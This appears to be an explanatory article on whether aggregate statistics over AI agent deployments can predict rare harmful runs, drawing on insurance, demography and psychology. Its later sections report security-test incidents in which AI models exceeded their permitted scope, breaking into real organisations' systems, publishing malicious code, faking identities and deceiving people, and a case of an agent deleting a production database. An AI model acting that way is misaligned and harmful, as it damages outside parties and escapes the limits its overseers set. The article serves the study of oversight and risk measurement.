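# Can summaries of many AI agent deployments predict the rare runs that cause harm?

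## What fleet summaries measure and what they are asked to predict

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running code, searching files or sending email. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent repairing a faulty program edits the code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, sometimes for hours and often without a person approving each step. Its mistakes can therefore do direct damage, such as deleting customer records, exposing a password or paying the wrong supplier. Such cases are rare and scattered among millions of uneventful ones. The companies that develop and operate agents monitor this activity largely through rates, averages and summaries, and they would like to use the same figures to predict the harmful cases. Whether they can depends on what exactly they want to predict and on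 how much an agent's uses differ in risk.

### From a single run to a fleet

A developer might sell a coding agent to five thousand firms. A bank lets the agent change its payment software without asking. A publisher lets the same agent read its website's code but has an employee approve every edit. Each of these is a deployment, which is an agent as one operator has configured it, with its own instructions, tools, permissions and memory. A run is the agent's work on one task from start to finish, and a deployment may make a handful of runs a week or tens of thousands. A fleet is all the deployments that the developer monitors together. A fleet summary is any figure or description computed over many runs, such as an error rate, an average running time, a monthly trend or a list of the most common uses.

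One published example is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The study used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions by agents) from the interface through which other firms' software uses Claude. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

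These are shares of actions, not of runs, because Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate requests from a customer into one session. The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions therefore doesn't show how many runs contain one. If every action had the same independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 tool calls would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one, but if a few deployments produced nearly all the irreversible actions, most runs would contain none.

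### Harm probability and the harm rate

When a run is about to start with a given model, the bank's permissions and a particular task, its harm probability, written p, is the share of runs that would end in harm if someone could repeat the same circumstances a great many times. Nobody observes p directly, since the run either causes harm or does not. The value of p also depends on what counts as harm. An operator who counts every wrong invoice will get a very different p from one who counts only break-ins.

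Now number the runs in a fleet from 1 to N and give each its own harm probability, p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. Their average is

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N.

If H of the N runs cause harm, the harm rate is H/N. The expected value of H is N × p̄, where p̄ is the average probability of harm across the runs, so the harm rate estimates p̄ no matter how much the probabilities vary between runs.

Heterogeneity is the variation in harm probability between deployments or circumstances. Suppose the bank and the publisher make the same number of runs, with a harm probability of 1 in 1,000 per run at the bank and 1 in 1,000,000 at the publisher. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which is half the bank's probability and five hundred times the publisher's. The tail is the small part of a fleet with the highest harm probabilities.

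A search that Anthropic described in September 2026 shows how large the differences can be in practice. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts, the written records of what models did, from tests, training environments and other logs. It found four incidents, made up of seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity. That is about one such run per 69 million transcripts.

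All seven, however, took place in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Four of the seven were repeats of a single exercise and involved attacks on the same target. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with a similar misconfiguration, one model, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, because the later exercise was simulated and the 481 million transcripts came from many models and many kinds of work, but these differences can't plausibly explain the gap between 1 in 69 million and 8 in 10.

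### Four things one might predict

People who ask whether a fleet is predictable may have any of four questions in mind.

- How many harmful runs will there be, say next month?
- How bad will the worst of them be?
- In which circumstances will they arise: which tasks, tools, permissions, combinations of instructions?
- Which run will it be, identified early enough for someone to stop it?

In the notation above, H is the number of harmful runs. Predicting the circumstances of harm means predicting how p changes with the features of a run, and predicting a single run means predicting whether run i causes harm. Predicting the worst case also requires severity, which p does not measure. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts a four-level severity scale from an American military safety standard. The scale runs from negligible failures,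 which software can handle, to catastrophic ones, which compromise the whole process and call for an immediate halt. Two fleets with the same harm rate can differ greatly in how many of their failures are catastrophic.

Motor insurance shows how different these questions are. An insurer covers 100,000 drivers, and 5% of them make a claim in an average year. If the drivers have accidents independently, the insurer can expect 5,000 claims with a standard deviation of about 70. In 19 years out of 20, the total will be within about 140 of the forecast, an error of under 3%. The insurer can make this forecast without knowing anything about any individual driver.

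If the same insurer tried to name the 5,000 drivers who will claim by picking at random, it would correctly name about 250. Now suppose it learns that 10,000 of its customers are under 25 and that 15% of these claim each year, against 3.9% of everyone else. It can use this to set prices, but if it names 5,000 young drivers, it will be right in about 750 cases and wrong in about 4,250. Most young drivers don't claim in a given year, and drivers in the lower-risk group make about 3,500 of the 5,000 claims. The forecast of 5,000 claims also doesn't determine how large the largest will be, since one collision with a fuel tanker can cost more than thousands of dented doors.

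An insurer can tolerate this ignorance because it pays after the event, and money repairs most of what it covers. An agent's operator often has to prevent the harm instead. A correct forecast that about three runs will publish the bank's passwords this quarter helps with planning, but the operator still has to identify those runs in time to stop them. How to do that is an open research question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists among its unsolved problems which signals during a run best predict an approaching failure, and suggests candidates such as changes in how often an agent calls its tools or how unpredictable its actions become.

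### Why developers watch through summaries

Agents make too many runs for people to read. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work, had more than 5 million weekly users in June, over six times as many as in February. Each user can start many runs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage data by OpenAI staff and academic collaborators, found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

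A person who spent five minutes on each of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's search would need about 40 million hours, or some 20,000 working years. Five minutes is optimistic, since the seven harmful runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Even with Claude as the reader, Anthropic closely reviewed only 9.2 million transcripts, under 2% of the total, which a cheaper first pass had selected for signs of internet access, such as web addresses.

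Privacy is a separate reason, because runs contain people's medical questions, legal troubles and unreleased products. Anthropic (2026), in an account of a pilot programme for outside researchers, describes how its tool Anthropic Insights handles this. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a researcher's questions about each, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and the percentage of conversations in each. The appendix to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that the company's own employees don't see the underlying conversations either when they use the tool for research, and that the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Dropping small groups protects people whose use is unusual enough to identify them, but it also hides unusual uses, which matters a good deal to anyone looking for rare runs.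 Anthropic concedes that errors in the categories are hard to catch, since no one can check them against the conversations.

Few people who test models before release think such tests are enough. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog argues that some unanticipated failures appear only when a model meets the full range of real use. Anthropic did not anticipate the break-ins because its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The company calls building tests that represent real deployment an open research problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) includes monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and treats each method as having its own limits.

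### The case for large numbers and the case against averages

The optimistic position starts from the arithmetic behind insurance. If the average probability of harm is 1 in 10,000, a million runs will produce 100 harmful ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. For 100 million runs, the average is 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 100. The relative error falls from 10% to 1%, and it will shrink further as agents are used more. The forecast still works when some deployments are riskier than others, as long as the mix stays the same, because the expected total is the sum of the probabilities for each run.

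Anyone who holds this position has to assume that runs go wrong more or less independently and that next month will resemble this one. A misconfiguration shared by many runs breaks the first assumption, and a new model version breaks the second. The seven harmful runs in Anthropic's search were not independent. But insurers still make useful forecasts despite hailstorms and changes in traffic law, and a developer who sees its harm rate double overnight has learned something important even without knowing why.

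The sceptical view is that an average mostly describes frequent, easy cases. Boston and colleagues imagine a system with a mean accuracy of 87% that performs reliably on routine work but fails unpredictably on the complex cases where mistakes matter most. For example, a system that is right in 95% of routine cases and 15% of complex ones would have this mean if there were nine routine cases for each complex one. The researchers accept that averages work well for narrow tasks with similar inputs and a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong, but argue that agents in fields such as auditing meet none of these conditions. Their experiment is only loosely related to the 87% illustration. They ran one early-stage auditing system 220 times on artificial documents, and the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones because faults in how the system's parts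 fitted together obscured the difference.

The sceptics have better evidence in a developer's own figures, although these cover running time and not harm. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stops lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Tracking only the median would have missed this change. Anthropic makes the same point about risk, writing that its reassuring averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier", where agents have high autonomy and the stakes are also high.

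Another objection is that a fleet-wide harm rate doesn't identify the cause of the harm. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Microphysics* that an observer can establish a regularity in a population of agents without learning which conditions at the level of individual agents are sufficient to produce it. They are discussing interacting agents, but the point also holds for a simple harm rate. A steady rate of 1 in 10,000 could come from a small risk in every run or from one badly configured deployment, and the two cases need different remedies.

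The two positions are largely compatible, because the optimists are mostly talking about the number of harmful runs and the sceptics about the other three predictions. The 99.9th percentile is itself a fleet summary, and so is the spread of results, which Boston and colleagues propose tracking alongside the mean as a remedy. The two sides still disagree about what finer summaries can predict. A developer can divide its fleet by task, permissions and customer, as an insurer divides drivers by age, and each division brings a group's average closer to the harm probability of the runs inside it. But each division also leaves fewer runs per group, so a group with no recorded harm may be safe or may just have too few runs for a rare harm to have appeared.

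## Why one average fits very different fleets

If a million deployments each make 100 runs a month, and about 100 of those 100 million runs cause harm, the harm rate is one in a million. Many different fleets could have this rate. In fleet A, every run has a harm probability p of 0.000001. In fleet B, 100 deployments have p = 0.01 for each run, perhaps because they share a faulty permission setting, and the other 999,900 have p = 0.

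Both fleets are expected to have 100 harmful runs a month. Fleet A makes 100 million runs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, while the 100 dangerous deployments in fleet B make 10,000 runs in total, each with a 1% chance. If runs go wrong independently, the monthly totals also vary by almost the same amount, with a standard deviation of 10 in fleet A and 9.95 in fleet B. A developer could therefore track the totals for years and still not know which fleet it had.

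The difference appears once the developer counts harmful runs deployment by deployment. These are the expected numbers for one month:

| Harmful runs in the month | Deployments in fleet A | Deployments in fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 999,900 | 999,937 |
| One | 100 | 37 |
| Two | 0.005 | 18.5 |
| Three | almost 0 | 6.1 |
| Four or more | almost 0 | 1.8 |

Each month, about 26 deployments in fleet B have two or more harmful runs. Fleet A averages 0.005 such deployments a month, or roughly one every 17 years. After a deployment in fleet A causes harm, the chance that it will do so again in its next 100 runs is 0.01%, the same as for any other deployment in that fleet. In fleet B, the chance after a harmful run is 63%.

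The two fleets therefore call for different responses. In fleet B, the developer can act on the 100 risky deployments without affecting the other 999,900 customers. If it suspends every deployment with a harmful run, it will suspend about 63 in the first month, which cuts the expected number of harmful runs from 100 to 37 in the second month. Doing the same again cuts it to 13 in the third. A better response is to look for what the 63 have in common, find the permission setting and correct it in all 100 deployments, including the 37 that had no harmful run by chance.

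In fleet A, the same policy would suspend about 100 deployments that are no worse than the rest and prevent an average of about 0.01 harmful runs in the following month. Only measures that apply to every run would help, such as further training of the model, a confirmation step before irreversible actions, or backups that limit the damage. In fleet B, a confirmation step on every run would be unnecessary for the 99.99% of runs that carry no risk.

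Sorting deployments by their observed harm rates does not show which fleet one has. In fleet A, the sorted list would show about 100 deployments with a rate of 1 in 100 and 999,900 with a rate of zero, which is exactly the description of fleet B. All 100 would be at the top by chance. A developer that trusted the list would investigate 100 configurations that were no riskier than the others, and would probably find something odd in several of them.

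### How many dangerous deployments a low average allows

The average does put a ceiling on the number of dangerous deployments. Suppose a share s of deployments has a harm probability of at least t. Those deployments alone contribute at least s × t to the fleet's average p̄, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So s × t can't exceed p̄, which gives

share of deployments with p ≥ t ≤ p̄ / t.

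This is Markov's bound. With p̄ at one in a million and t at 1 in 100, the share is at most 1 in 10,000, or 100 of the million deployments. Fleet B has exactly 100, so the average alone can't give a tighter bound. For t = 1, the bound allows one deployment that causes harm on every run, which alone would produce the 100 harmful runs.

An auditor who hears that a fleet's harm rate is one in a million can thus rule out a thousand deployments with p = 0.01, but can't tell whether there are 100 or none. The bound also rises quickly as t falls. Up to 10,000 deployments could have p = 0.0001, and when t equals the average, the bound is 100% of the fleet, which excludes nothing.

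The developer can only estimate p̄ from the harm rate. With 100 observed harmful runs, the true average could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.2 per million, so a careful auditor would put the ceiling nearer 120 deployments than 100. The calculation also assumes that all deployments make the same number of runs. When they don't, the bound limits the share of runs that come from dangerous deployments, and many small deployments can be very dangerous without moving the average much. Estimating how high p goes in the tail is a separate problem that requires information about p itself.

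### What repeated runs add

Suppose each deployment had made only one run, recorded as a 0 or 1. For a deployment picked at random, the chance of a 1 is the average of p, however p varies. We would therefore expect one harmful run in a million from both fleet A and fleet B. Even a billion such records would let us estimate only that average, not how p varies between deployments. Matilda's *Ecological fallacy*, a page on a research-methods website at Utrecht University, gives a similar example about people. If 1% of teenagers in a survey report a panic attack in the past two weeks, it doesn't follow that any given teenager has a 1% chance of one. A few may have frequent attacks and most none, and asking each teenager once can't show whether this is the case.

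The fleets differ in the chance that two runs of the same deployment both cause harm. This chance is the average of p², which statisticians call the second moment of p (the first moment is the average of p, the third is the average of p³, and so on). It is one in a trillion for fleet A and one in a hundred million for fleet B, which is ten thousand times higher even though the fleets have the same mean.

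Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, explain the idea with coins. If a great many coins are each flipped twice, and about a quarter land heads both times, a quarter tails both times and half once each way, nearly all the coins must be fair. The equal split between heads and tails overall means the average chance of heads is one half, and any real variation among the coins would produce extra double heads and double tails. For example, if half the coins had two heads and half had two tails, each flip would still come up heads half the time, but no coin would ever show one of each. Two flips per coin are therefore enough to show whether the coins in a large collection differ, even though they reveal very little about any particular coin.

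The method extends to fleets with more runs. To estimate the second moment, the developer counts pairs of harmful runs within the same deployment and divides by the number of possible pairs. Two harmful runs in a deployment make one pair, three make three, and four make six. Each deployment's 100 runs form 4,950 possible pairs, so each fleet has 4.95 billion. Fleet B produces about 50 harmful pairs a month, which gives the correct second moment of one in a hundred million. Fleet A produces 0.005 harmful pairs a month.

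Dividing the second moment by the average gives the chance that a deployment with a known harmful run will cause harm on another given run. The developer needed to know this chance before suspending anybody, and it is 1 in 100 for fleet B and 1 in a million for fleet A. Tian and colleagues suggest using the estimated population in this way, as a starting point for estimates about its members. In their coin example, if the whole collection looks fair, the sensible estimate for a coin that landed heads twice is close to one half, even though its observed heads rate is 100%.

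Triples of harmful runs identify the third moment, and so on, but moments higher than the number of runs per deployment can't be identified. For example, a third fleet with 162 deployments at p = 1/180, two at p = 1/20, and the rest at p = 0 has the same average and second moment as fleet B. If every deployment made only two runs, no number of deployments would distinguish the two fleets, although the worst deployments in the third fleet are five times as dangerous as any in fleet B. Tian and colleagues show that with t runs per deployment, any method of estimating the distribution of p will have an expected error of more than 1/(4t) for some fleet, however many deployments there are. They measure error by how far, on average, one must shift the values of p to turn the estimated distribution into the true one.

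In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) trace this problem to F. M. Lord's work on psychological testing in the 1960s. Lord wanted to know how ability varied among a large number of people who had each answered only a few questions. Vinayak and colleagues note that it doesn't matter which person got which score, so a histogram of how many people got none right, one right, two right and so on contains all the information in the scores about the distribution of ability. Their method picks the distribution that makes the observed histogram most probable. When there are very many individuals and only a few observations (t) of each, the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, as fast as any method can achieve. Treating each individual's observed rate as the true one, as in the sorted list of deployments, gives an error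 that shrinks only as 1/√t.

A developer's table of deployments by number of harmful runs is such a histogram. It summarizes the fleet without naming any customer, and it distinguishes fleet A from fleet B within a month. To build it, the developer must know which runs belong to the same deployment. To suspend a customer, the developer must also keep a record of the names.

The theory fits rare harms imperfectly. By the measure of error that Tian and colleagues use, fleets A and B are only two millionths apart, while the general guarantee for 100 runs per deployment has a limit of 0.0025. That is far too coarse to distinguish the fleets, and only comparing their second moments directly does so. Tian and colleagues say they have in mind probabilities that aren't vanishingly small, and they point to separate work on rare genetic mutations for those that are. Counting pairs also assumes that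 runs within a deployment are independent. If a corrupted file makes an agent fail, and the operator restarts the task twice with the same result, the three failures count as three harmful pairs even though they have one cause. Agents that affect one another can produce similar clusters of failures.

### Trends that no deployment follows

So far, each deployment has kept the same p and stayed in the fleet. But real fleets gain and lose deployments, so the average can rise or fall without any deployment's p moving in the same direction.

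Suppose that half of 1,000 new deployments are fragile, with a 10% chance of a harmful run each month, and half are sturdy, with a 1% chance. The developer withdraws a deployment as soon as it causes harm. In the first month the fleet's failure rate is 5.5%. A year later about 141 of the fragile deployments and 443 of the sturdy ones remain, so the failure rate is

(141 × 10% + 443 × 1%) / 584 ≈ 3.2%.

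The rate has fallen by more than 40%, although no deployment has become any safer. It fell because the fragile deployments left faster than the others, and it will approach 1% as they continue to leave. A manager might wrongly credit the drop to better prompts or more experienced operators.

Demographers call this frailty selection. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects examples from many fields. The rate at which released prisoners reoffend falls with time since release. Gradual reform could explain this, but the same curve could also come from two groups with constant risks, one that had reformed by the day of release and one that never would. New machines often break down at a high rate that soon drops, possibly because the defective ones fail first.

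The fleet's rate can fall even while every deployment gets worse. If each deployment's monthly risk in the example rises by 2% of its current value every month, each surviving deployment is 27% riskier after a year, but the fleet's rate has fallen from 5.5% to 3.7%. A developer watching only the fleet's trend would wrongly conclude that each customer's deployment was getting safer.

Selection can also spoil a controlled experiment. Suppose the developer randomly gives half of the new deployments a safeguard that cuts the fragile ones' risk from 10% to 5% a month and does nothing for the sturdy ones. In the first month, 3% of the protected deployments fail, compared with 5.5% of the unprotected ones. After a year the monthly rates are 2.5% and 3.2%, so the safeguard seems to be wearing off. After two years they are 2.1% and 1.8%, so it seems to be doing harm. The safeguard still halves the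 risk of every fragile deployment, but the protected group now has a larger share of fragile deployments because fewer of them have failed. Vaupel and Yashin warn that randomisation does not prevent this, because it makes the two groups alike only at the start.

A developer can sometimes notice the effect. If nobody has changed the model, the settings or the tasks, each deployment's risk should be roughly constant, so a fleet rate that keeps falling suggests that the deployments differ. Vaupel and Yashin see a useful clue in this kind of mismatch between what theory predicts for individuals and what happens in the population. The developer should also expect new customers to fail at a rate of 5.5%, whatever the current rate among existing customers.

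Changes in the work that agents do can also reverse a trend. Suppose a fleet performs routine and risky tasks, and the developer releases an upgrade that halves the harm rate on both. If operators shift enough of the agent's work to risky tasks over the same period, the fleet's overall harm rate can still rise.

| | Routine tasks | Risky tasks | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 1 per million (99% of runs) | 100 per million (1% of runs) | 1.99 per million |
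| After the upgrade | 0.5 per million (90% of runs) | 50 per million (10% of runs) | 5.45 per million |

The fleet's harm rate has nearly tripled, although the upgraded agent is half as likely to cause harm on every type of task. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every subgroup changes or reverses when the data are combined. The standard remedy is to compare the two versions of the agent on the same mix of tasks. On the old mix, the upgraded agent would have a harm rate of 0.995 per million, half the old rate. On the new mix, the old agent would have a rate of 10.9 per million, so a developer that withdrew the upgrade because the fleet's rate rose would double the harm.

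The rate of 5.45 is still correct. Over 100 million runs, it means 545 harmful runs, up from 199, and whoever has to deal with the damage should prepare for 545. Whether the upgrade is to blame depends on why the mix changed. If operators were going to hand over riskier work anyway, the upgrade prevented half of the harm. If they did so because the new version seemed trustworthy, then in an ordinary sense the upgrade caused the increase. Vaupel and Yashin give a medical example of the second kind, in which a cure for lung cancer might lead more people to smoke, which would raise their risk of heart disease.

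### Comparing groups instead of runs

A developer that distrusts the overall average will usually compare groups, for example by plotting each customer's harm rate against the share of its runs in which the agent can change files. Customers that grant write access more often can have lower harm rates even if write access raises the risk for every customer. Suppose it doubles the risk at both a bank and a start-up. The bank grants write access in 80% of runs and has a harm rate of 2 per 100,000 with it and 1 without. The start-up grants it in 20% of runs and has rates of 20 and 10. The bank's overall rate is 1.8 and the start-up's is 12, so a developer comparing only these totals could wrongly conclude that write access is harmless or even protective.

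The ecological fallacy is inferring what is true of individuals from figures about groups. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) gave the classic demonstration, using the 1930 US census, which covered about 97 million people aged ten and over. About 10% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3% of the native-born, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy among individuals was positive, at +0.118 (correlations run from −1 to +1, and 0 means no linear relation). Yet states with a higher percentage of foreign-born people tended to have less illiteracy. The correlation was −0.526 across the 48 states and −0.619 across the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions.

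The correlation between race and illiteracy was positive at every level, but it rose from 0.203 among individuals to 0.773 among states and 0.946 among divisions. Robinson argues that larger groups usually give stronger correlations. This is a problem for someone reading a dashboard, because the coarsest summary is likely to show the strongest pattern.

Group percentages don't show how often two traits occur in the same run. If 100 of a customer's 1,000 runs had write access and 10 of the 1,000 caused harm, then all 10 harmful runs may have had write access, or none of them. Both possibilities give the same two percentages, 10% and 1%, and Robinson's correlation between groups uses only those percentages. To find out which is true, the developer needs a cross-tabulation, which counts the harmful runs that had write access.

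Group-level data matter too. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed the same census with a statistical model that included both individuals and states. Differences in racial and immigrant composition couldn't explain the large differences in illiteracy between states. State laws that segregated schools had a strong effect, most of all on Black residents. Once the model allowed for differences between states, the individual-level associations became considerably weaker. The researchers warn of an "individualistic fallacy" as well as the ecological one. A developer could make the same mistake by examining harmful runs one at a time, blaming each on its prompt and overlooking a setting that the customer applies to every run.

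### From the group to the person

Psychologists face a version of the problem closer to a developer's, because they often want to know how one person changes over time but have data on many people at one moment. In the standard example, faster typists make fewer errors because they are more practised, but any one typist makes more errors when typing faster. A process is called ergodic when the pattern across people matches the pattern within each person. This requires that everyone follow the same statistical model and that the model not change over time.

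Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured how far real data depart from this. They took six existing studies in which participants had supplied repeated measurements, mostly of mood. They calculated each correlation both across all participants on a single occasion and across all occasions for a single participant.

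The group data and the individual data gave statistically indistinguishable means for 14 of 15 variables, but their correlations agreed less often. In a sample of 78 people, depressed mood and worry had an average correlation of 0.71 across people but 0.40 within a person. The average correlations agreed in four of nine such comparisons. In all nine, the spread of correlations from person to person was 2.09 to 4 times as wide as the spread from one group calculation to the next. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that every group calculation gave a positive correlation between fear and avoidance, while some individuals showed no correlation and a few showed a negative one.

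The ratio of spreads needs careful reading because the group calculations reuse the same people on different occasions, so their results were bound to be similar. Their narrow spread shows how stable the group result is, not how well it fits an individual. But people did differ by more than chance would explain. With about 130 surveys per person, chance alone would scatter the individual correlations between depressed mood and worry by roughly 0.08. The scatter was 0.21, even after the researchers removed the carry-over from one survey to the next.

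*Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, analysed brain scans of more than 4,000 young people who had to press a button when an arrow appeared but hold back if a stop signal followed. The relation between brain activity and reaction time differed widely depending on whether the researchers compared people with one another or followed each person from trial to trial, and in some brain networks it reversed. The two analyses used slightly different measures of brain activity, which may explain part of the difference.

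None of this evidence concerns AI agents, and copies of one model may resemble each other more than people do, but the arithmetic still applies. If a developer finds that deployments with longer runs cause more harm, it doesn't yet know whether limiting run time would make any of them safer, because the deployments with longer runs may be the ones with harder tasks.

### When the average is enough

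An average is enough to answer any question in which each run counts in proportion to its own p, such as how many harmful runs to expect. If every harmful run costs the same, fleets A and B need the same budget for next month. A change that halves every p halves the expected harm in both. A developer choosing between two models for the same mix of tasks can also compare their averages, if it cares only about the total.

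The average can mislead when a quantity doesn't rise in proportion to p. The chance that a deployment causes at least one harmful run in 100 is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which levels off as p grows. Fleet A therefore harms about 100 different customers a month, while fleet B harms about 63, some of them repeatedly. For growth, the average errs in the opposite direction and gives too low a total. *Microeconomic Structure determines Macroeconomic Dynamics. Aoki defeats the Representative Agent* (Solomon and Golo, 2018) criticises economic models that replace a varied population with one average member. It shows that a population spread over many sites can grow in total even when the average growth rate is negative, because the few sites with positive growth eventually outweigh the rest. If 999 deployments each lose 10% of their runs every year and one gains 20%, the average growth rate is about −10%.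 Yet after 50 years the fleet makes nine times as many runs as at the start. Almost all of them are in the one growing deployment, so the fleet's harm rate is close to that single customer's harm probability.

Averages also work within a group whose members are enough alike. Adolf and Fried argue in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, a reply to Fisher and colleagues, that ergodicity is a matter of degree. Group results can carry over to individuals once the analyst accounts for the sources of difference, either in the statistical model or by design. Their example of design is the clinical trial, in which random assignment lets doctors read the result as the effect on an average patient, assuming conditions stay stable over time. That assumption failed in the safeguard experiment because the developer kept withdrawing deployments. Comparing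 only the first month would have given the right answer.

In fleet B, the relevant difference is the permission setting. If the developer splits the fleet by that setting, it gets one group with an average of 0.01 and another with an average of zero, and each average is exactly right for every deployment in its group. If it splits the fleet by country or company size instead, and the faulty setting is equally common everywhere, every group will have the same misleading average of one in a million. Even twenty breakdowns of this kind would look thorough without revealing the difference in risk between deployments.

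## How copies of the same model come to differ in risk

All agents built on one model run on the same weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how likely each possible next word is. Two copies given the same text therefore assign the same probability to every possible reply. People differ from birth, so one might expect averages to describe a fleet of copies far better than they describe a group of people.

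Copies of the same model can differ in risk because they work in different circumstances. The weights fix how an agent is likely to respond to a given input, but the risk also depends on which inputs it receives and what its actions can affect. If copies at a bank and a publisher make the same faulty edit, the bank may lose payment records, while an employee at the publisher rejects the edit.

### What varies between copies

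Operators give copies of the same model different instructions, tools and permissions. One operator may forbid an action that another's instructions never mention. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers*, a list of reported failures, includes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted a software engineer's production database during local testing. Another copy of that model, on a machine without access to a production database, could have run the same command without causing harm.

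Copies can also differ in memory. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and an agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary it writes itself. Engineers call this compaction. Two copies with the same instructions can behave differently because one summary includes a warning that the other omits.

Longer runs are more likely to cause harm, even if nothing else varies. If every action had the same independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a run of 10 actions would have a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and a run of 2,000 actions would have an 18% chance.

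The outside world also changes from run to run. A server may be down, or a web address may have a new owner. The operator often has no record of these changes, so even a complete description of a deployment leaves out part of what determines p.

### Seven runs that reached real systems

Several of these differences were present in the seven harmful runs that Anthropic found among its transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces the runs to four Claude models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. Each model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions wrongly said that the model had no internet access, and they did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. The safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models were off,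 as is standard in such tests.

The remaining differences came from chance events in the environment. Opus 4.7's fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. The research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours, then searched for it elsewhere. The version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running, and it tried to give up seven more times. Mythos 5 followed a hint in the exercise to a public software registry and published malicious code there, which 15 outside systems installed.

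Run length also mattered. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it came across the real company. With a limit of 1,000 actions, the same run would have counted as an ordinary failure to solve the exercise.

The rate of 1 in 69 million is for all the transcripts in Anthropic's wider search. An earlier, narrower count, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 security-test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found six of the seven harmful runs, a rate of about 1 in 23,500.

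The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, which made 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took such action in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their combined 44.

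In the simulated exercise that Anthropic built afterwards, the model could solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope. An automated AI auditor simulated the surrounding environment. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

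| Runs counted | Harmful or unsanctioned runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Security tests with possible internet access | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated exercise | 82% of 150 | 4 in 5 |

### How far the comparison holds

The rows of this table count slightly different things. AISI's figure includes any action beyond the intended scope, and its investigation found no resulting real-world harm. The 481 million transcripts are not from customer deployments, and many of those runs had no internet connection through which Claude could harm anyone. So 1 in 69 million is not an estimate of how often Claude causes harm when customers use it, and 82% is even less suitable as one. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary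 use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Anthropic also chose the scenario after the fact, and even a chance accident can look inevitable if it is described narrowly enough. The simulated exercise avoids the worst of this problem because it produced new runs, and harm occurred again in most of them. But the auditor tries to draw out misbehaviour, which probably raises the rate of harm. Anthropic also doesn't know how often an impossible task and ambiguous permission occur together in real deployments.

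The replication was a simulation, and the models often treated it as one. In 76% of its severely harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in its written reasoning. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. The 82% rate may therefore partly reflect how Mythos 5 behaves when it correctly detects a test. AISI's exercise is a useful check because its internet connection was real, and the rate there was still 21%.

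Even if the true probability of harm in such circumstances were only 1%, it would still be almost 700,000 times the rate across all 481 million transcripts. If all seven harmful runs had come from circumstances with a 30% probability of harm, the whole collection would have contained only about 23 such runs, too few to appear as a category in any list of common uses.

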